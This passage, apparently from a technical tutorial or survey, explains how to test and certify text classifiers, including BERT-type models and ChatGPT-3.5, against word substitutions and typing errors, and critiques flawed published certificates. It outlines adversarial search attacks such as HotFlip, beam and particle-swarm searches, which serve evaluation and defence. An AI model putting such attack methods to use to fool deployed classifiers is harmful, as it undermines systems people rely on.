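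Huang and colleagues allowed up to three changes in film reviews and two in news texts. They tested networks with ordinary training, with random variants added to the training data, and with adversarial training. In adversarial training, HotFlip generates new variants throughout training and the network learns to label them correctly. The last column of the table, calculated from the other three, is the number of documents lost under attack divided by the number lost in the exhaustive check.

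| Changes | Training | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy in exhaustive check | Share of vulnerable documents that the attack found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors, film reviews | ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% | 62% |
| | random variants | 79.8% | 37.8% | 13.7% | 64% |
| | adversarial | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% | 8% |
| Typing errors, news | ordinary | 89.5% | 75.4% | 65.1% | 58% |
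| | random variants | 88.4% | 77.5% | 72.0% | 66% |
| | adversarial | 90.5% | 85.5% | 81.6% | 56% |
| Synonyms, film reviews | ordinary | 84.8% | 71.3% | 69.8% | 90% |
| | random variants | 85.4% | 72.7% | 71.6% | 92% |
| | adversarial | 85.0% | 76.8% | 74.6% | 79% |

Under attack, the adversarially trained network looks about equally robust to typing errors (74.9%) and synonyms (76.8%). The exhaustive check lowers the synonym figure only slightly, to 74.6%, but lowers the typing-error figure to 25.8%. Among reviews that survived the attack, it found a flip in about 3% for synonyms and about 66% for typing errors.

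Huang and colleagues point to the size of the admissible set as an explanation. With three synonyms allowed, no review had more than 5,136 variants, and a beam search can test a fair share of them. With three typing errors allowed, the largest set had 1,436,026 variants. The results for ordinary training in the last column fit this explanation. HotFlip found 90% of the vulnerable documents with synonyms, where the sets were small, and about 60% with typing errors, where they were much larger.

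The sets of misspelled reviews were the same for all three networks, so their size alone does not explain the fall to 8%. The network with the 8% figure had trained on HotFlip's own output. Compared with ordinary training, this adversarial training raised accuracy under attack by 38 points but accuracy in the exhaustive check by only 15.5, so most of the apparent gain was resistance to HotFlip's particular search. The effect does not always occur, since the same training made little difference to the share that HotFlip found on news texts. Networks trained with interval bounds, a method of proof, had the same accuracy under attack as in the exhaustive check for both kinds of typing error.

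Some of the missed flips needed only one replacement. HotFlip failed on "hollywood too rarely provides", where changing "provides" to "gives" flips the prediction, and on "you 've seen them a million times", where changing "seen" to "sern" does. With one synonym allowed, the largest set had 49 variants, so trying them all would have been quick.

A search yields only a lower bound on the worst error in the set, so accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy. How loose that bound is depends on the attack. For this reason, Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2020) judge classifiers by exhaustive accuracy in *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training*. They add that sets of texts are easy to list but hard for gradient-based attacks to explore.

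Newer evaluations still rely on attacks alone. *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models* (Alajmi, Salman and Ahmad, 2026) tests five BERT-type models with six attacks. The two word-level attacks change words in order of importance, measured with SHAP, which assigns each word a share of the prediction. The paper reports that adversarial training improved resilience overall. That may be right, but given Huang and colleagues' result, it would be more convincing if the improvement also held under a search that was not used in training.

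### Random sampling

A tester can also pick variants at random. This is a poor way to find rare flips, but unlike the other searches it comes with a guarantee that holds for any classifier. Suppose a share p of the admissible set keeps the right label. Draw N variants, independently and with equal probability for each, and call the share of correct labels among them p̂. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, says that the probability of an error of ε or more is limited:

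P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2Nε²).

To keep this probability below a chosen δ, the right-hand side must be smaller than δ. Dividing by 2, taking logarithms and solving for N gives

N > ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

Yang and colleagues chose ε = 0.025 and δ = 0.005. This makes ln(400) 5.99 and 2ε² 0.00125, so N must exceed 4,793, which their 5,000 samples do. With probability over 99.5%, each estimate is within 2.5 percentage points of the true value. The formula does not include the size of the admissible set, so 5,000 samples give the same guarantee for 10^31 variants as for 10,000.

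Yang and colleagues applied this to 1,000 test texts per task, with up to a quarter of the words replaced. For 90.66% of the IMDB texts, BERT gave the right label to more than 90% of the random variants. Yet under the same limit, their search found flips for 89.9% of the correctly classified reviews. So most reviews have a flip, even though most of their random rewordings still get the right label. Yang and colleagues take this to explain why BERT is robust to ordinary variation in wording but easy to fool on purpose.

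When a sample contains no flips, a tighter bound applies. If a share q of the variants were flips, 5,000 draws would miss them all with probability (1 − q)^5000. Setting this probability to 0.05 gives q ≈ 0.0006, so with 95% confidence, at most about 0.06% of the variants are flips. For N draws, the bound is approximately 3/N. For a review with 10^31 variants, 0.06% still allows 6 × 10^27 flips.

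A random sample can easily miss a single flip in a large set. If exactly one of Huang and colleagues' 1,436,026 misspelled versions were a flip, 5,000 random draws would have about a 0.35% chance of finding it. In the five-word review at r = 2, where 4 of the 19 texts are flips, ten random draws have about a 91% chance of finding at least one.

Sampling every variant with equal probability also means that almost all draws have as many replacements as the budget permits. With 20 positions, five candidates each and r = 4, about 95% of the variants have exactly four replacements and only 100 have one. A sample of 5,000 will most likely contain no one-word variants. A reader would find flips among these the most alarming, and there are few enough to check exhaustively. A sensible approach is to run all 4,850 variants with one or two replacements and sample from the rest.

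To draw every variant with equal probability, the program should first pick the number of replacements in proportion to how many variants have that number, using the earlier counting formula, and then pick positions and words. Picking the number of replacements evenly from 0 to 4 would make one-word variants thousands of times too common, and the result would apply to a different population. If a text violates the constraints, the program should discard it and restart the draw from the beginning. Repairing the text by swapping in another word would favour some variants over others.

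### Certificates for random changes

In *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026) certify prompts against random changes in format, such as different numbering, and in text, such as typing errors and invisible characters. They tested Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-3-7B on classification tasks, with 200 prompts per task and 200 altered copies of each prompt.

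The per-example certificate uses the margin, the distance between the model's internal representation of a prompt and the boundary where its answer would change. Zhou and colleagues estimate how far random changes shift this margin on average and how much the shift varies. If the margin is large enough relative to both, a probability inequality guarantees that the model answers correctly on at least 90% of the random changes. This guarantee applies to one prompt and is the kind of statement that Yang and colleagues make by counting labels.

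With the more permissive of two inequalities, the average share of certified prompts was 8% to 9% for format changes and 9% to 32% for text changes, depending on the model. Zhou and colleagues then subtracted the predictable part of the shift from the model's output scores. This raised the shares to between 17% and 56% for format changes and between 14% and 64% for text changes, usually with some loss of accuracy on unaltered prompts. In tests, accuracy on altered copies of certified prompts was close to 100%.

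The population certificate extends the guarantee to new prompts from the same source. If s of m held-out prompts have a certificate, then with confidence 1 − ψ the model answers a new, randomly altered prompt correctly with probability at least

0.9 × (s/m − √(ln(2/ψ) / (2m))).

The square root accounts for chance in which prompts were chosen. Zhou and colleagues held out 30 of the 200 prompts (15%) and set ψ = 0.05. The square root is then about 0.25, so the guarantee could not exceed 68% even if all 30 prompts had certificates. The best average they report is 42.8%, for Qwen on text changes.

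Neither certificate covers the worst case. Up to 10% of the changes to a certified prompt may produce a wrong answer, and Zhou and colleagues state that their changes are random, not adversarial. They also estimate the range of the shifts from half of the altered copies, so a rare, large shift absent from that half could weaken the guarantee.

### Making a failed search informative

Finding no flip is stronger evidence of robustness when the tester has tried several search methods with different weaknesses. Adding a second greedy search with another word ranking helps little, because both try to lower the score one word at a time. A better combination is a beam search, a particle-swarm search with several random seeds, and a random sample. If the classifier went through adversarial training, at least one method should be unrelated to the attack used in training. The tester should count a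 document as vulnerable if any method finds a flip, and publish the total number of distinct admissible variants tested across all methods.

The result of a search also depends on how many queries it is allowed. *PivotAttack* (2026) compares three searches that use only the classifier's predicted label, with a limit of 100 queries per text. Against one classifier, they found flips for 45% to 51% of short film-review sentences but only 12% to 17% of Yelp reviews. A hundred queries can test only a small share of the possible replacements in a long review, so the lower rate is weak evidence that Yelp reviews are harder to flip. On a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 language model, the gap between the best search and the others widened as the limit rose from 50 to 500 queries, so a ranking of attacks at one limit may not hold at another.

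It helps to plot the share of documents with a flip against the number of queries. If the curve is still rising when the search stops, more queries would probably find more flips. A flat curve means more queries with the same method would find few new flips, but another method may find more. In Yoo and colleagues' experiments on Yelp and film reviews, greedy searches with a word ranking found more flips at first, but beam search and greedy search over all words later overtook them.

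The most useful step is calibration, which means measuring how often the search succeeds where the answer is known.

1. Choose documents and budgets for which an exhaustive check is feasible. Use the same classifier, candidate lists and constraints as for the real test.
2. Run the exhaustive check and note which documents have a flip.
3. Run the search on those documents with its usual settings, and record the share in which it finds a flip.

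Suppose the search finds flips in 45 of 50 vulnerable documents, a success rate of 90% with a 95% confidence interval of about 78% to 97%. If half of all documents are vulnerable, then in a batch of 100 the search would find no flip in 55, but 5 of those 55 (9%) would have one. With a success rate of 50%, it would find no flip in 75, and 25 of those (a third) would have one.

The success rate on short documents may not carry over to long ones, because the same number of queries covers a smaller part of a larger set. Other factors also affect how hard a search is. Yang and colleagues compared three searches that used the same candidates. On long IMDB reviews, TextFooler found flips in 71.4%, a particle-swarm attack in 87.1% and their own beam-like search in 89.9%. On 956 single sentences, TextFooler found flips in only 323, while their own search found flips in 621. TextFooler therefore found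 at most 52% of the vulnerable sentences but may have found up to 79% of the vulnerable reviews, probably because a long review offers many more ways to change the prediction.

The rarity of flips matters most. A document that survives a search probably has few flips or none, so the average success rate over all vulnerable documents overstates how well the search finds rare flips. If the exhaustive check counts every flip in each calibration document instead of stopping at the first, the tester can report the success rate separately for documents where, say, fewer than one variant in a thousand is a flip.

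When a document is too long for a full check, the tester can still check small budgets exhaustively and use search only for larger ones. A review with 100 replaceable words and five candidates for each has 500 variants with one replacement and 123,750 with two. Checking them all takes about two minutes at 1,000 texts per second. If none is a flip, the review is robust at r = 2. For larger budgets, the tester can report that the named searches found no flip, along with the number of queries and the success rate from calibration.

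## Proving robustness without listing every variant

A failed search leaves the question open, but we can prove robustness without checking every variant by bounding the classifier's score over a larger, simpler set that contains them all. If even the lowest possible score on that set keeps the original label, no variant changes the prediction. If the bound is too low to show this, the document may still be robust.

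A method is sound if it never certifies a document that has a variant with a different prediction. It is complete if it also never leaves a document undecided. An exhaustive check is both sound and complete. The methods below are faster but incomplete, and some published versions turn out to be unsound as well.

### Intervals from layer to layer

Jia and colleagues used interval bound propagation, which computes a lowest and a highest possible value for every number inside the network.

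1. At each position, take the vectors of the original word and all its candidates. Record the smallest and largest value in each coordinate. These limits form a box that contains all the vectors.
2. Pass the box through a linear layer, which multiplies its inputs by weights and adds them up. For the lowest output, use the low end of every input with a positive weight and the high end of every input with a negative weight. For the highest output, do the reverse.
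3. At a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves the rest alone, apply the function to both ends. This works for any function that never decreases.
4. For a product of two uncertain numbers, multiply the ends in all four combinations and keep the smallest and largest result. For a softmax, which turns scores into shares that add up to 1, a word's largest share comes from its own highest score and everyone else's lowest.
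5. At the output, certify the document if the correct label's lowest score is above every other label's highest score.

The rules in steps 2 and 3 came from computer vision, where the inputs already vary over continuous ranges. Jia and colleagues added the box in step 1, which turns a list of separate words into such ranges. They also added the rules in step 4, which are necessary for networks with memory cells or attention.

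In the five-word review, we can treat each word's weight as a vector with one coordinate. With the original candidates, the boxes are [0.2, 1.0] for "moving", [0.3, 0.8] for "funny" and [−0.4, 0.1] for "film". Adding them and subtracting 0.85 gives [−0.75, 1.05]. The lower end is negative, so this calculation does not certify the prediction. If "humorous" and "movie" are the only candidates, the interval is [0.25, 1.05], which is entirely positive, so one calculation certifies all four texts.

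Because each box contains all the candidates at its position, the calculation lets every word change at once and ignores any limit on the number of replacements. *Certified Robustness under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) describes how Huang and colleagues included such a limit. They ran every text with a single change through the first layers, drew a box around the results and stretched it to allow more replacements. If those layers are linear, three replacements shift the result by the sum of three single shifts. The average of those shifts lies within the original box, so their sum lies within the box stretched threefold.

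### Why intervals can be too wide

Suppose a network computes relu(z) − relu(z) + 0.1 for some z between 0 and 1. The output is always 0.1. Interval arithmetic gives [0, 1] for each relu term, so their difference gets [−1, 1] and the output [−0.9, 1.1]. This range includes impossible values such as −0.9 because the calculation treats the two terms as independent, although both come from the same z.

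The box around the word vectors also loosens the bounds, because it contains points that match no candidate word. Suppose a word has the vector (0, 0) and its only candidate has (1, 1). A layer that subtracts the second coordinate from the first gives 0 for both words, but the box also contains (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the interval is [−1, 1]. If one axis ran along the line between the two words, the box would shrink to the segment joining them and the interval would contain only 0. Jia and colleagues let the network learn a transformation of its word vectors and drew the boxes around the transformed vectors. Without this step, they could not train a convolutional network to more than 52.2% certified accuracy on their development set.

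Splitting the set into pieces and bounding each one separately gives tighter bounds. In the example with z, a piece of width w has a lower bound of 0.1 − w, so eleven equal pieces are enough for a proof. For a document, the tester can split one position's candidate list in two, then split again wherever the bound still fails. If the splitting continues, each piece eventually contains a single text, on which the intervals are exact. The procedure therefore always determines whether the prediction can change, but in the worst case it runs the classifier on every variant.

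Another remedy replaces boxes with zonotopes, shapes that record how different numbers depend on the same inputs. If we write z as 0.5 + 0.5e, where e lies between −1 and 1, the two relu terms cancel and the output is exactly 0.1. Abad Rocamora and colleagues cite two papers that apply such ideas to synonym replacement in transformers.

### Training a network so that the bound works

Interval bounds are almost useless for a network with ordinary training. Jia and colleagues therefore trained networks on a weighted sum of the usual loss and the highest loss that the intervals allow. The second term favors weights that keep the intervals narrow. At the start of training, they shrank each box to the original word's vector, then let it grow to full size. Using full-size boxes from the start lowered certified accuracy by 5 points.

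The table compares this with ordinary training and with training on randomly chosen variants. The attack is a genetic search. Any number of words may change, but in SNLI they must all be in the second sentence.

| Task and network | Training | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews, convolutional network | ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| | random variants | 35.2% | 0.3% |
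| | interval bound | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| SNLI, sum of word vectors | ordinary | 40.5% | 2.3% |
| | random variants | 68.5% | 7.7% |
| | interval bound | 75.0% | 72.7% |

The true robust accuracy lies between the last two columns. For the SNLI network trained on random variants, it could be anywhere from 7.7% to 68.5%, so the low certified figure is not evidence that the network is fragile. For the IMDB network trained with the bound, the gap is only 0.8 points. Of 1,000 reviews, 742 are proven robust and 750 survived the attack, which leaves eight undecided.

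Training with the bound lowered accuracy on unaltered IMDB reviews from 89% to 81%, and on SNLI from 83% to 79%. The IMDB network reached only 86% on its training data, so it was underfitting, and making it deeper or wider did not help. An LSTM, which reads a text word by word, reached 63.0% certified accuracy on IMDB. Jia and colleagues suspect that the bound becomes looser over the LSTM's many steps.

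Certification itself is fast. The convolutional network's 1,000 certificates took 5 seconds, while the genetic attack on the same reviews took over 3 hours.

### Bounding how fast the output can change

Growth bounds limit the slope of the network instead of tracking intervals. Bouri and Saoud define a growth bound matrix M, whose entry M_ij is at least as large as the slope of output i with respect to input j anywhere in the input domain. If a replacement moves each input j by δ_j, then

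|F_i(x') − F_i(x)| ≤ Σ_j M_ij |δ_j|.

In the film review, the score rises by exactly 1 for each unit of word weight, so every entry is 1. The largest single replacement changes a weight by 0.8, so the score stays at or above 1.05 − 0.8 = 0.25. This certifies the review at r = 1.

The matrix is the same for every document, so a tester needs to compute it only once. But it reflects the steepest slope anywhere in the domain, which may occur far from the document being tested. Bouri and Saoud add the sum of the matrix's entries to the training loss. For a BiLSTM on IMDB, this lowered the sum from 96.50 to 45.33. Each pass through the training data took 25 seconds, compared with almost five minutes with interval bounds.

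Bouri and colleagues extended the idea in *S-GBT* by also limiting curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. Their bound is

|F_i(x') − F_i(x)| ≤ Σ_j M_ij |δ_j| + ½ Σ_jk T_ijk |δ_j||δ_k|,

where T limits the second derivatives. They describe the resulting certificates as tighter, but this inequality can't be tighter than the first one, because it adds a term that is never negative. Curvature would help if the first term used the actual slope at the document instead of the worst slope anywhere. Any benefit of *S-GBT* must therefore come from what the extra penalty does to the network during training.

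The networks are small. The convolutional network has 128 filters and processes three, four or five words at a time, and the BiLSTM has a hidden size of 64. For the BiLSTM, the *S-GBT* bound covers only the last step in each direction and treats the network's memory of earlier words as one more input. A proof about a word near the start of a review would have to chain the bounds through all the steps between that word and the end. Bouri and Saoud also report results for BERT, but they use BERT to supply the word vectors, and the matrix covers only the layers on top. Replacing one word can change BERT's vectors for all the others, and the matrix doesn't limit the size of those changes.

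The 2025 paper's headline "certified robust accuracy" is 84.3% on IMDB, and the 2026 paper's is 90.7% on Yahoo questions. Both figures measure accuracy under a particle-swarm attack. Neither paper's main results include the share of texts for which the inequality proves robustness.

The comparison between the two methods is also doubtful. The 90.7% is a share of only the texts that the network classified correctly before the attack, which were 63.3% of the Yahoo texts. About 57% of all texts were therefore both classified correctly and unaffected by the attack. The older method's 67.3% matches the figure in the 2025 paper, which describes a random sample of test texts and doesn't mention excluding misclassified ones. If that figure is a share of all texts, *S-GBT* did about 10 points worse on this measure, not 23.4 points better as reported.

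### Certificates for character edits

Abad Rocamora and colleagues published certified figures for a different admissible set. Their method, LipsLev, covers every text within a given edit distance, which is the fewest characters you must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. "Film" and "films" are one edit apart, while "film" and "movie" are five apart. Every candidate in the film review, including "flick", is at least three edits from the word it replaces. A certificate at distance 2 therefore covers none of those replacements, though it covers thousands of misspellings that no synonym list contains.

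One method computes a Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how much one edit can change the margin between two labels. It finds a limit for each layer and multiplies these limits to get the constant. Dividing the margin by the constant and rounding down gives the number of edits that cannot change the label. During training, the method divides each layer's output by that layer's limit, which keeps the constant at 1 or below. With a margin of 2.3, the label is then guaranteed not to change under one or two edits.

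The networks have one convolutional layer, character vectors of length 150 and a hidden size of 100. On AG News, a collection of short news texts on four topics, the best version classified 74.80% of unaltered texts correctly.

| Method | Distance 1 | Distance 2 | Average time at distance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 62.20% | 46.47% | 7 seconds |
| Exhaustive check | 62.07% | too slow | 29 seconds |
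| Intervals | 29.10% | not available | 32 seconds |
| LipsLev | 38.80% | 13.93% | 0.01 seconds |

Of the texts that the exhaustive check found robust at distance 1, LipsLev certified 63% and intervals certified 47%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to intervals, because Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained the networks for the Lipschitz bound. Training with intervals was impractical because each text had up to 85,686 altered versions. At distance 2, the true share of robust texts is between 13.93% and 46.47%.

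Constraining the slope this tightly lowers accuracy. On short film-review sentences, the same kind of network reached 86% to 89% accuracy with ordinary training, but with no certificates. The constrained networks reached 63% to 67%, with 7% to 11% certified. Penalising the Lipschitz constant instead of fixing it could raise the certified share to 55.7%, but only because the network gave almost every sentence the same label.

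### Voting over masked copies

Randomized smoothing, the method behind *SAFER*, needs no access to the network's layers. It certifies the smoothed classifier, which takes a vote over randomly altered copies of the text. Zeng and colleagues make each copy by keeping s of the text's n words, chosen at random, and replacing the rest with a mask symbol.

Suppose an attacker replaces d words. If a copy hides all d of them, it looks the same as it would have without the attack, and so it gets the same label. Only copies that show at least one replaced word can vote differently. There are C(n, s) ways to choose the words to keep, and C(n − d, s) of them avoid the replaced words. The share of votes for any label can therefore change by at most

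1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s).

For n = 20 and s = 4, this is 1 − 3,876/4,845 = 0.20 for one replacement and 1 − 3,060/4,845 = 0.37 for two. With two labels, the top label still wins if it keeps more than half the votes. The prediction is therefore certified against one replacement when the top label has more than 0.70 of the votes, and against two when it has more than 0.87. For three replacements the limit is 0.51, so even a unanimous vote isn't enough to certify the prediction.

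The certificate holds whatever words the attacker inserts, but it applies to the smoothed classifier, which can behave quite differently from the original. In the film review, if each copy keeps one word and the mask has a weight of 0, only the copy that shows "moving" scores above 0 (1.0 − 0.85 = 0.15). The other four score below 0, so the smoothed classifier labels the review "negative" with 0.80 of the votes. One replacement can lower this share by at most 0.20, which leaves at least 0.60. The smoothed classifier is therefore provably robust at r = 1, but it gives the opposite label from the original classifier.

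Zeng and colleagues reduce this problem by training the underlying network, RoBERTa, on masked texts. The share of words they could mask depended on the task. On AG News, masking 40% of the words gave 96.2% accuracy and a median certificate of one replacement, while masking 90% gave 91.1% and a median of five. On short film reviews, masking 80% lowered accuracy to 81.4%, and at 90% the network did no better than guessing.

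Long texts have too many copies to run, so the tester samples some and computes a lower confidence limit for the top label's share. If 72% of 5,000 sampled copies receive that label, the 95% limit is about 0.71, enough to certify one replacement in the 20-word example. With 1,000 copies, the limit is just under 0.70, too low to certify the replacement. The 95% confidence level applies to each document separately, so a large test set can contain some false certificates.

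### A shortcut that breaks the proof

Zeng and colleagues' published certificates use a smaller limit than the formula above. The researchers multiply the formula's limit by β, the probability that a copy showing at least one replaced position originally voted for the winning label. The inequality is correct if β is calculated for the positions the attacker chooses. But they estimate β by averaging over random positions, and an attacker would not choose positions at random. They find that this average is close to the winning label's overall share of votes, and use that share instead.

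This can fail, for example, on a 20-word text when each copy keeps one word. Suppose the classifier labels 16 of the 20 copies positive, a share of 0.80. Seven replacements can affect 7/20 = 0.35 of the copies. With β = 0.80, the estimated remaining share is 0.80 − 0.80 × 0.35 = 0.52, which is above 0.5 and so certifies seven replacements. But an attacker who replaces seven of the 16 positive words leaves only nine positive copies out of 20, and the label changes. Setting β = 1 gives 0.80 − 0.35 = 0.45, which is below 0.5, so seven replacements are correctly not certified.

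The difference also matters for texts of realistic length. For a 44-word news text with four words kept, certifying five replacements requires a share of about 0.83 with the shortcut and 0.89 without it. The medians of five and two replacements that Zeng and colleagues report may therefore be too high. A tester who wants a proof should use β = 1.

### Voting over synonyms

*SAFER*, by Ye and colleagues, makes each copy by replacing every word with one drawn at random from that word's set of related words. The certificate depends on how much the sets of a word and its synonyms overlap. If "moving" and "touching" have the same set, swapping them doesn't change how the copies are made, so it doesn't change the vote. If the sets share 95% of their words, one swap can shift a label's share of the vote by at most 0.05, and three such swaps by at most 1 − 0.95³ ≈ 0.14. *SAFER* certifies the document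 if the top label's share exceeds the second's by more than twice the maximum total shift.

In the film review, suppose that each word shares one set with its two candidates. Every variant then produces the same random copies, spread evenly over the 27 texts. The original classifier labels 16 of these texts positive and mislabels the other 11. The smoothed classifier therefore labels all 27 positive with 59% of the votes, so it is robust at r = 3 even though the original classifier is not.

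Ye and colleagues let every word change at once. With 50 replaceable words and 95% overlap at each, the possible shift would be 0.92, and even a unanimous vote would not be enough to certify the prediction. A long review can therefore get a certificate only if nearly all its words share a set with their synonyms. Larger sets make this more common but distort the text more. When Ye and colleagues raised the maximum size from 20 words to 100, certified accuracy on IMDB rose from 65.58% to 81.16%. At 1,000 words it fell to 65.13%, because accuracy on unaltered reviews dropped to 67.54%.

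With the same kind of convolutional network, the method of Jia and colleagues certified 79.74%. *SAFER*'s main advantage is that it also works with BERT, where it certified 87.35% of IMDB reviews, using 5,000 copies per review and a 1% chance of error. This figure covers synonyms with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. Bouri and Saoud list *SAFER* with 9.5% accuracy on IMDB under TextFooler. The two results are compatible because TextFooler's default rules also admit words with a similarity as low as 0.5.

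In *Text-CRS*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023) extended smoothing from replacing words to reordering, inserting and deleting them. For replacement, they add noise to the word vectors that makes close synonyms more likely than distant ones. For reordering they shuffle positions, for deletion they randomly blank out vectors, and for insertion they use Gaussian noise. The insertion certificate also applies to the other operations. They report an average certified accuracy of 81.7% for LSTM and BERT models on three datasets. This figure averages over several types of attack, so it isn't directly comparable to the 87.35% for *SAFER*.

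### Large language models

Interval and Lipschitz methods have not been scaled to models of this size. Zhang and colleagues note that interval-type methods, including one for transformers, work only on models with few, small layers. Abad Rocamora and colleagues add that the slope of a standard transformer has no upper limit, so it has no Lipschitz constant. Smoothing needs only the model's answers, so it works even when the model is available only through a company's interface.

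*CluCERT*, which Wang and colleagues published in December 2025, applies randomized smoothing to ChatGPT-3.5, an old model by then. A language model first cuts the less informative words from the text. The program then makes 1,000 copies of the shortened text, replacing random words in each with synonyms. It groups the copies by meaning and keeps the largest group. ChatGPT-3.5 classifies each copy in that group, and the most common label becomes the prediction.

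| Method, all on shortened texts | Film-review sentences | AG News |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 1.24 | 2.78 |
| Gaps filled by a language model | 1.38 | 3.08 |
| *CluCERT* | 1.58 | 3.51 |

The numbers are averages of the certified number of replacements. Their nominal confidence is 95%, but the argument is missing several steps. *CluCERT* takes the same shortcut as Zeng and colleagues, replacing the worst-case factor with the top label's share of votes. The proof also assumes that two copies are identical whenever they hide all the replaced words. That is true if the words are masked, but *CluCERT* fills each gap with a synonym of the hidden word. If an attacker replaces "moving" with "boring", a copy that hides this word may contain "dull" where it would have contained "touching".

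Keeping only the largest group causes a similar problem, because the attacked text may produce a different group and the proof doesn't limit the difference. Finally, the certificate covers only the shortened text, and a replacement in the full text could change which words the language model cuts. The averages are therefore better treated as estimates of stability than as proofs.

The next table sets out what each type of certificate covers.

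| Method | Admissible set | Classifier | Confidence | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals (Jia and colleagues) | all combinations of listed candidates | the network itself | certain, apart from rounding | small convolutional network or LSTM |
| Growth bounds (Bouri and Saoud; Bouri and colleagues) | all vectors within given distances | only the layers the bound covers | certain, apart from rounding | small networks, some on top of BERT |
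| LipsLev (Abad Rocamora and colleagues) | all texts within k character edits | the network itself | certain, apart from rounding | one convolutional layer |
| *SAFER* (Ye and colleagues) | all combinations of listed synonyms | smoothed | 99% per document | BERT |
| Masking (Zeng and colleagues) | any words at up to d positions | smoothed | 95% per document if β = 1 | RoBERTa |
| *Text-CRS* (Zhang and colleagues) | replacing, reordering, inserting or deleting words, within a radius | smoothed | statistical | BERT |
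| *CluCERT* (Wang and colleagues) | any words at up to d positions of the shortened text | smoothed | nominally 95%, proof incomplete | ChatGPT-3.5 |

Plain masking with β = 1 remains valid for a language model of any size. It remains valid even if the model labels the same text differently from run to run, provided that the answers are independent and their probabilities depend only on the text. However, the model has to label texts with most of their words missing, and users have to receive the result of the vote, not the model's answer to the original text.

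A 20-word text has 4,845 masked copies that keep four words. If the model always gives the same text the same label, running it on all of them gives the vote without sampling error. An exhaustive check of up to two replacements (r = 2), with five candidates for each word, takes almost the same number of runs, 4,851. It shows whether the original classifier withstands two replacements from the list. Masking can prove that the smoothed classifier withstands two replacements by any words, but only if the top label gets more than 87% of the votes.

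## Adding up verdicts over a test set

Researchers usually report one percentage for a whole test set instead of a verdict for each document. That percentage depends on how they count documents on which the check was inconclusive.

Suppose a tester draws 1,000 film reviews at random, including "a moving and funny film". Every replaceable word has two candidates, and at most two words may change (r = 2). The tester treats the classifier as a black box. For each correctly classified review, they run the variants one at a time, starting with those that have one replacement, and stop at the first flip or after 5,000 queries. This invented log has four outcomes:

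| Outcome | Documents |
|---|---|
| Misclassified before any replacement | 60 |
| Flip found | 640 |
| Every variant tested, no flip | 180 |
| Stopped at the query limit, no flip so far | 120 |

The tester can calculate several figures from the log:

- Accuracy is the share of documents that the classifier labels correctly before any replacement, 940/1,000 = 94%.
- The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified documents for which the search found a flip, 640/940 = 68.1%.
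- Accuracy under attack is the share of all documents that the classifier labels correctly and for which the search found no flip, 300/1,000 = 30%.
- Certified accuracy is the share of all documents with a correct label and a proof that no flip exists. A complete list of variants is such a proof, so this is 180/1,000 = 18%.
- Robust accuracy is the share of documents that the classifier labels correctly along with all their variants. The 180 fully checked documents qualify and the 120 unfinished ones might, so it lies between 18% and 30%.

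Accuracy under attack equals accuracy × (1 − attack success rate), here 0.94 × 0.319 = 0.30. The attack success rate alone is therefore not enough to work out how many documents the classifier still gets right. At the same rate of 68.1%, a classifier that starts at 50% accuracy would fall to 16%.

### The order of the figures

For any one classifier, admissible set and collection of documents,

certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack ≤ accuracy.

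If a document has a valid robustness proof, no search can find admissible word replacements that change its prediction. So if a paper reports a certified accuracy above the accuracy under attack, either the two figures were measured under different conditions, the proof is faulty, or the attack used texts outside the admissible set.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues measured all four figures for one character edit. For each dataset, the table shows the version of their network with the highest robust accuracy. Fake-News is a collection of news articles.

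| Dataset | Certified by LipsLev | Certified by intervals | Exhaustive check | Under attack | Unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 14.57% | 16.06% | 48.78% | 48.81% | 69.95% |
| IMDB reviews | 31.37% | 61.50% | 67.43% | 67.43% | 74.57% |
| Fake-News | 91.33% | 91.33% | 92.00% | 92.00% | 98.00% |

Here the attack is almost exactly right and the certificates can be far too low. The opposite happened with Huang and colleagues' adversarially trained network, where the attack missed most of the reviews that typing errors could flip. The midpoint between the two bounds is therefore not a sensible estimate.

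Certified accuracy can exceed accuracy under attack when the two are measured under different conditions. For example, a smoothed classifier's certified accuracy is not a lower bound on the original classifier's accuracy under attack.

Complete methods also leave a gap when they run out of time. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) checked classifiers of handwritten digits against small changes to the image, with a limit of 20 minutes per image. For one network, they settled every image and found a robust accuracy of exactly 95.62%. For another, they could only bound it between 69.19% and 85.64%. An older method had proofs for 372 images on which theirs timed out. The test set has 10,000 images, so adding those proofs would raise the lower bound to 72.91%. Testers can always pool results this way, because one valid proof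 or one flip from any method settles a document.

The gap can be much wider. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) tests Mamba, a type of network that reads text in order and keeps a running summary. For a Mamba with ordinary training, the certificates and attacks show only that robust accuracy is between 0% and about 50%.

Published names add to the confusion. By three current uses of "robust accuracy", the invented log has three different values:

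- *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) defines true robust accuracy much as above, but then shortens its name for the certified share to "robust accuracy". That gives 18%.
- SecML-Torch's *secmlt.metrics package*, part of the documentation for a security-testing library, uses the term for accuracy over several attack runs. That gives 30%.
- *AdaptDel* (2025), which proposes a form of randomized smoothing that deletes words, uses it for the share of non-skipped documents on which an attack fails or exceeds 7,200 seconds. If the skipped documents are the 60 misclassified ones, that gives 300/940 = 31.9%.

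### What software calls a failed attack

TextAttack's *GoalFunctionResult class* lists four status codes for a result: succeeded, searching, maximizing and skipped. "Skipped" is for documents that the classifier gets wrong from the start, and "maximizing" is for attacks that push a score as far as possible instead of aiming for a different label. None of the four codes indicates that the program has tested every variant.

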